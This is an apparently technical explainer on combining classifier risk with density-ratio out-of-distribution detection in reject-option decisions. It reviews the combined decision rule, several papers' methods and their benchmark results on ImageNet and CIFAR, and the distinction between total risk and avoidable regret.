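$$\text{accept when}\quad R(x) + c_{\text{miss}}\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,r(x) \le c_{\text{rej}}.$$

For example, let $c_{\text{rej}} = 0.3$, $c_{\text{miss}} = 20$ and $\pi = 1\%$. The density ratio then has a weight of $20 \times 0.01/0.99 \approx 0.202$.

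| $R(x)$ | Accept up to $r(x)$ = | Probability of being OOD at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 1.39 | 1.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25% |
| above 0.30 | never | – |

Separate limits on $R$ and $r$ would not give the same decisions. An input with $R = 0.25$ and $r = 1$ is below the highest acceptable value of each, but its total is 0.45, so the detector should reject it.

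If $\pi = 0$, the rule becomes $R(x) \le c_{\text{rej}}$. This is Chow's rule, from Chow's 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to answer. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that when all wrong labels have the same loss, the best score for this purpose is the probability of error, not the entropy of the class probabilities. The two scores can rank inputs differently. With class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the error probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. With one class at 0.6 and four at 0.1, the error probability is lower, at 0.4, but the entropy is higher, at 1.23.

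If $R$ is the same for every input, the rule becomes a threshold on the density ratio:

$$r(x) \le \frac{(c_{\text{rej}} - R)(1-\pi)}{c_{\text{miss}}\,\pi}.$$

The combined rule is the earlier cost threshold with a false-alarm cost that varies between inputs. This cost is $c_{\text{fa}}(x) = c_{\text{rej}} - R(x)$, because rejecting an in-distribution input costs $c_{\text{rej}}$ but avoids an expected loss of $R(x)$. When $R(x)$ exceeds $c_{\text{rej}}$, the false-alarm cost is negative, and the detector should reject the input even if it is certainly in-distribution.

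In the running example, with $r(x) = e^{3x-4.5}$ and the same costs, suppose that half the inputs from each source look clear, with $R = 0.02$, and half look ambiguous, with $R = 0.5$, regardless of $x$. For an OOD input, $R$ is the loss we would expect if the input were in-distribution.

| Rule | Cost per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 457 |
| Reject everything | 297 |
| Density ratio alone, with its best threshold | 268 |
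| Chow's rule alone | 258 |
| Combined rule | 174 |

The density ratio is the best possible detector of OOD inputs, but using it alone here reduces the loss by only about 10% compared with rejecting everything. It accepts many ambiguous inputs, and limiting the resulting errors means rejecting many clear ones too.

### Limits instead of costs

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove the combined rule and allow for a cost of rejecting OOD inputs, which they subtract from $c_{\text{miss}}$. They note that the costs are hard to specify because classification losses and rejection costs often have different units. They also consider a developer who minimises the classifier's error on accepted in-distribution inputs while capping the false-alarm and miss rates. In another version, the developer caps the share of OOD inputs among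 accepted inputs instead of the miss rate. The best score always has the form $R(x) + \mu\,r(x)$, where the weight $\mu$ depends on the caps.

In a synthetic test, the detector had to accept at least 70% of in-distribution inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With the density ratio alone, the classifier's error rate on accepted in-distribution inputs was 15.7%, compared with 14.3% for a fixed combination of the ratio and the conditional risk, and 13.3% for the best combination. The conditional risk alone could not meet the requirements. The fixed combination had a lower AUROC than the ratio (0.86 against 0.88), so choosing between them by AUROC would have favored the ratio, despite its higher classification error.

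Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study a simpler objective:

$$\min\ (1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{acc}} + \alpha\,M \quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-F \ge \varphi.$$

Here $M$ and $F$ are again the miss and false-alarm rates, $E_{\text{acc}}$ is the classifier's average loss on accepted in-distribution inputs, and $\varphi$ is the smallest share of in-distribution inputs that the detector must accept. The optimal score is

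$$R(x) + \frac{\alpha\,\varphi}{1-\alpha}\,r(x).$$

The base rate does not appear, which Franc and colleagues consider an advantage because it is often unknown and changing. But the developer still has to choose $\alpha$, and a sensible choice depends on how common OOD inputs are. For example, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\varphi = 0.9$ give the ratio a weight of 0.9. The cost rule gives it the same weight if a miss costs 20 and the base rate is 4.3%.

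Their theorem holds for any fixed classifier, provided $R$ is that classifier's conditional risk. They also prove that the best classifier for in-distribution inputs remains the best when OOD inputs are present. A developer can therefore train the classifier first and build the detector around it.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead cap the share of all inputs that the detector rejects, as when a clinic has limited time for reviews. They arrive at the same kind of weighted sum, with Chow's rule and the ratio threshold as special cases, and describe it as a confidence threshold that varies between inputs. With the costs used above, the detector accepts an input only if the classifier's highest class probability is at least $0.7 + 0.202\,r(x)$. An input with a ratio of 1 needs a confidence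 of 90%, and the detector rejects every input with a ratio above 1.49.

### Why confidence alone is not enough

Many detectors reject inputs whose highest class probability is low. This method can fail even when the OOD inputs are objects from a class missing from the training data, because the probabilities of the known classes still add up to 1.

Suppose a classifier has classes for cats and dogs, and foxes are the missing class. The first column below gives the probabilities for an image that probably shows a cat or a dog, and the second gives them for an image that probably shows a fox.

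| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of cat / dog / fox | 50% / 40% / 10% | 9% / 1% / 90% |
| Ideal cat–dog classifier's output | 56% / 44% | 90% / 10% |

A confidence threshold rejects the first image before the second, although the second is nine times as likely to show a fox. Both outputs are correct for a classifier that considers only cats and dogs, so better training on those two classes would not help.

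*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same paper, shows that the optimal detector for such cases can be written as one that rejects when confidence is *above* a threshold, rather than below it as in normal practice. High confidence is still not suspicious in general, because the threshold is different for each input and depends on the unknown class. The preprint also constructs cases in which the known classes are all equally likely at every input, so confidence is constant and contains no information about the missing class.

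### Estimating the risk and the ratio

When all wrong labels are equally bad, both research groups estimate $R(x)$ as 1 minus the classifier's highest class probability. If the classifier is overconfident, this estimate is too low.

For the ratio, Franc and colleagues use a clean in-distribution sample and an unlabelled sample that mixes both kinds of input. As explained earlier, a classifier trained to separate two such samples estimates the stream ratio $1-\pi+\pi\,r(x)$, which cannot fall below $1-\pi$. Ordinary logistic regression has no such floor. Their method, POSCOD, adds one, by modelling the odds that an input comes from the unlabelled sample as

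$$a + e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x)},$$

where $\phi(x)$ contains the input's features, with a constant added, and training determines $\theta$ and $a$. With equal sample sizes, $a$ estimates $1-\pi$, so the method recovers the base rate of the unlabelled sample as well as the ratio. The model is exact if the features of both kinds of input are normally distributed with the same covariance. Recovering the base rate also requires the familiar assumption that $p_{\text{out}}$ is not a mixture that includes $p_{\text{in}}$.

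Narasimhan and colleagues also use an unlabelled mixture, but they estimate its base rate from inputs that are certain to be in-distribution. At such inputs $r = 0$, so the stream ratio equals $1-\pi$. In their experiments they use randomly chosen in-distribution images instead, which is safe only if the two distributions barely overlap. If every input can come from either source, the stream ratio averages exactly 1 over in-distribution inputs, whatever the base rate. In the earlier example with three kinds of input, the average is $0.05\times2.8 + 0.15\times1.2 + 0.80\times0.85 = 1$, so the method would estimate that the stream contains no OOD inputs.

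Their second method needs only in-distribution data. It replaces the inverse ratio in the formula with an existing OOD score, which is not guaranteed to behave like a ratio of densities. Franc and colleagues extend Fang and colleagues' impossibility result by proving that no method using only in-distribution data can approach the optimal rule for every pair of distributions. Such a method may still work well on particular datasets.

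### Results on photographs

Franc and colleagues tested a classifier trained on ImageNet with five sets of OOD images. They compared their weighted sum with SIRC, an earlier method by Xia and Bouganis that transforms the two scores and then multiplies them. The table shows the mean of two rates, the error rate on accepted ImageNet photographs and the miss rate, averaged over all acceptance rates and given in percent. Lower values are better.

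| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| Estimated ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| Both, multiplied (SIRC) | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Both, added (POSCOD) | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

On four of the five sets, the estimated ratio does worse than confidence alone because half of the objective is now classification error. Adding the two scores cuts the result by about half or more relative to either score alone, except on OpenImage-O and NINCO, where the reduction relative to confidence is slightly smaller.

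The advantage over SIRC is less certain than the table suggests. When Franc and colleagues estimated the ratio with ordinary logistic regression, SIRC improved to 4.34 on iNaturalist and the sum worsened to 5.15. On OpenImage-O the two methods tied at 7.22. The sum is optimal when the risk and ratio are known exactly, but a different formula can do better when they are rough estimates.

POSCOD also had unusually good data. Half of its unlabelled sample consisted of OOD images from the same set as the test images, which the usual detectors have no access to. When Franc and colleagues replaced the learned ratio with ASH, a detector that needs no OOD data, adding confidence hardly helped. On SSB-hard the result went from 19.04 for ASH alone to 18.74 for the sum.

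Narasimhan and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images. Their measure weights an accepted OOD image three times as heavily as a wrong label and averages the loss over different rejection rates. The "residual" in the table is an existing OOD score that measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary.

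| Method (lower is better) | House numbers | Places | LSUN | LSUN, resized | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.344 |
| SIRC with the residual | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.383 | 0.311 |
| Weighted sum with the residual | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.321 | 0.264 |
| Weighted sum, ratio learned from other OOD images | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.243 | 0.187 | 0.249 |
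| Weighted sum, ratio learned from the same OOD set | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.209 | 0.215 | 0.218 |

The weighted sum beats SIRC in every column, using the same two scores. Learning the ratio from a varied collection of other photographs helps on some sets but not on house numbers. The residual does much better there and requires no OOD data. Learning the ratio from an unlabelled sample that contains the right kind of OOD image works well on every set, even though only 10% of the sample was OOD.

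On ImageNet, the weighted sum with the residual was the best method on five of eight OOD sets but did worse than confidence alone on the other three. When Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the residual with the total size of the features, the sum did worse than confidence alone on all eight. An optimal formula can therefore do worse than confidence alone if one of its inputs is a poor proxy for the density ratio.

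### Can a classifier's uncertainty reveal an input's origin?

Most commonly used detectors compute their score from the classifier's uncertainty or its features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this approach is fundamentally wrong. A classifier that separates cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. Its uncertainty is about which known label fits best, and the distance between features measures how unusual the input is in terms of the features learned for that task. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution.

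The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, supports this with experiments on both kinds of score. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then received photographs of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance between features separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because dogs and cats had very similar features.

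Li and colleagues also asked how much information the features of four ImageNet classifiers contain. They trained a linear "oracle" classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, which a real developer could not do, and it still made errors on difficult OOD sets. They call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the features. That is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The oracle did better than the usual detectors, so the features contained useful information that the detectors did not use. Choosing the most informative feature directions using OOD images raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing something about $p_{\text{out}}$.

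One test of uncertainty used ImageNet photographs that show several objects and could reasonably have several labels. These images are in-distribution, but classifiers are unsure about them, and uncertainty separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Scores based on uncertainty also missed many OOD images, on average more than 60% across 14 models at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Some popular remedies have drawbacks. Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most unfamiliar classes but lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. Adding an "unknown" class worked only for OOD inputs similar to the examples used to train that class. When a classifier for keyboards and porcupines was trained to treat cups and skyscrapers as unknown, it could recognise bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters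 or mice.

Changing how the classifier is trained and which features the detector uses can partly answer this criticism. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing the features of each class into tight clusters harms OOD detection, and that combining features from several layers and rescaling them to equal length improves it. Better features reduce the errors but don't determine which differences matter.

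The best defense of using the classifier's uncertainty is that detecting OOD inputs is often not the final goal. If the aim is to avoid bad predictions, the optimal score should include uncertainty about the label, as an estimate of $R(x)$. Rejecting an in-distribution photograph with two equally good labels is an error in an OOD benchmark, but it is the right decision when $c_{\text{rej}} = 0.3$. This argument justifies only half of what people use uncertainty for. When the classifier confidently labels a dog as a truck, $R(x)$ is low and only the density ratio can lead to a rejection, so Li and colleagues are right that the classifier's uncertainty is no substitute for the density ratio.

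They found that adding confidence to the Mahalanobis distance did not consistently beat either score alone. This is weak evidence against the combined rule, because they measured only how well the sum separates the two distributions, and the density ratio alone is already optimal for that.

One of their examples also shows that an OOD input need not be a dangerous one. They took a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used a dataset called SNLI as OOD. Uncertainty missed more than 95% of the SNLI inputs at 5% false alarms, which is no better than random rejection. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may answer many of its questions correctly. Charging a fixed $c_{\text{miss}}$ for each accepted input would then be a mistake. Let $R_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss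 on an OOD input at $x$, and suppose that any rejection costs $c_{\text{rej}}$. The detector should accept when

$$P(\text{in}\mid x)\,R(x) + P(\text{OOD}\mid x)\,R_{\text{out}}(x) \le c_{\text{rej}}.$$

If the classifier does equally well on both kinds of input, $R_{\text{out}} = R$ and the density ratio drops out. In a related recommendation, Li and colleagues say that developers should often want a model to handle images from a new hospital correctly instead of flagging them.

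### Avoidable errors

A classifier's risk has two parts. Suppose people label a blurry photograph "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time. The best possible answer is "cat", which is wrong with probability 0.4. A classifier that answers "dog" is wrong with probability 0.6, so its excess error, or regret, is 0.2. In general,

$$R(x) = A(x) + E(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the risk of the best possible classifier and $E(x)$ is the regret.

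Which part matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If a clinician can order a biopsy and settle the diagnosis, rejecting avoids both parts and the combined rule holds as it stands. But suppose the clinician sees only the same photograph and, at best, makes the best possible decision. Rejecting an in-distribution input then costs $c_{\text{rej}} + A(x)$. The ambiguity is on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves

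$$E(x) + c_{\text{miss}}\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,r(x) \le c_{\text{rej}}.$$

Paplhám and colleagues analyse the trade-off between total risk and regret when there are no OOD inputs. If a developer caps both, the optimal score is a weighted sum of $A$ and $E$, with at least as much weight on $E$ as on $A$. Equal weights give Chow's rule. If all the weight is on $E$, the detector rejects only inputs where the classifier makes avoidable errors.

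Rejecting inputs to minimise risk or regret differs from detecting OOD inputs. In a one-dimensional prediction problem where every quantity is known, minimising risk means rejecting the region with noisy outcomes, minimising regret means rejecting inputs where the predictor is far from the best possible one, and detecting OOD inputs means rejecting the region with little training data.

They then compared fourteen methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They used the labels to estimate the best possible prediction and, from that, each model's regret. The correlation between the methods' ranking by regret and their ranking on OOD inputs was only 0.18 for near OOD inputs and 0.04 for far ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

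Random variation in training doesn't explain the disagreement, because the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93. However, fourteen methods are a small sample. If we treat them as a random selection, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.65. The result also depends on the loss and the dataset. The figures above are for log loss. With two other losses, the correlations on CIFAR-10H ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. For estimating people's ages from photographs, the correlations were 0.64 for near OOD inputs and 0.47 for far ones.

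Ranking by Chow's criterion agreed much better with ranking by regret, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, where risk and regret were high on mostly the same images. The correlation fell to 0.25 on a dataset of tree photographs, where training on many human labels per image had removed much of the avoidable error.
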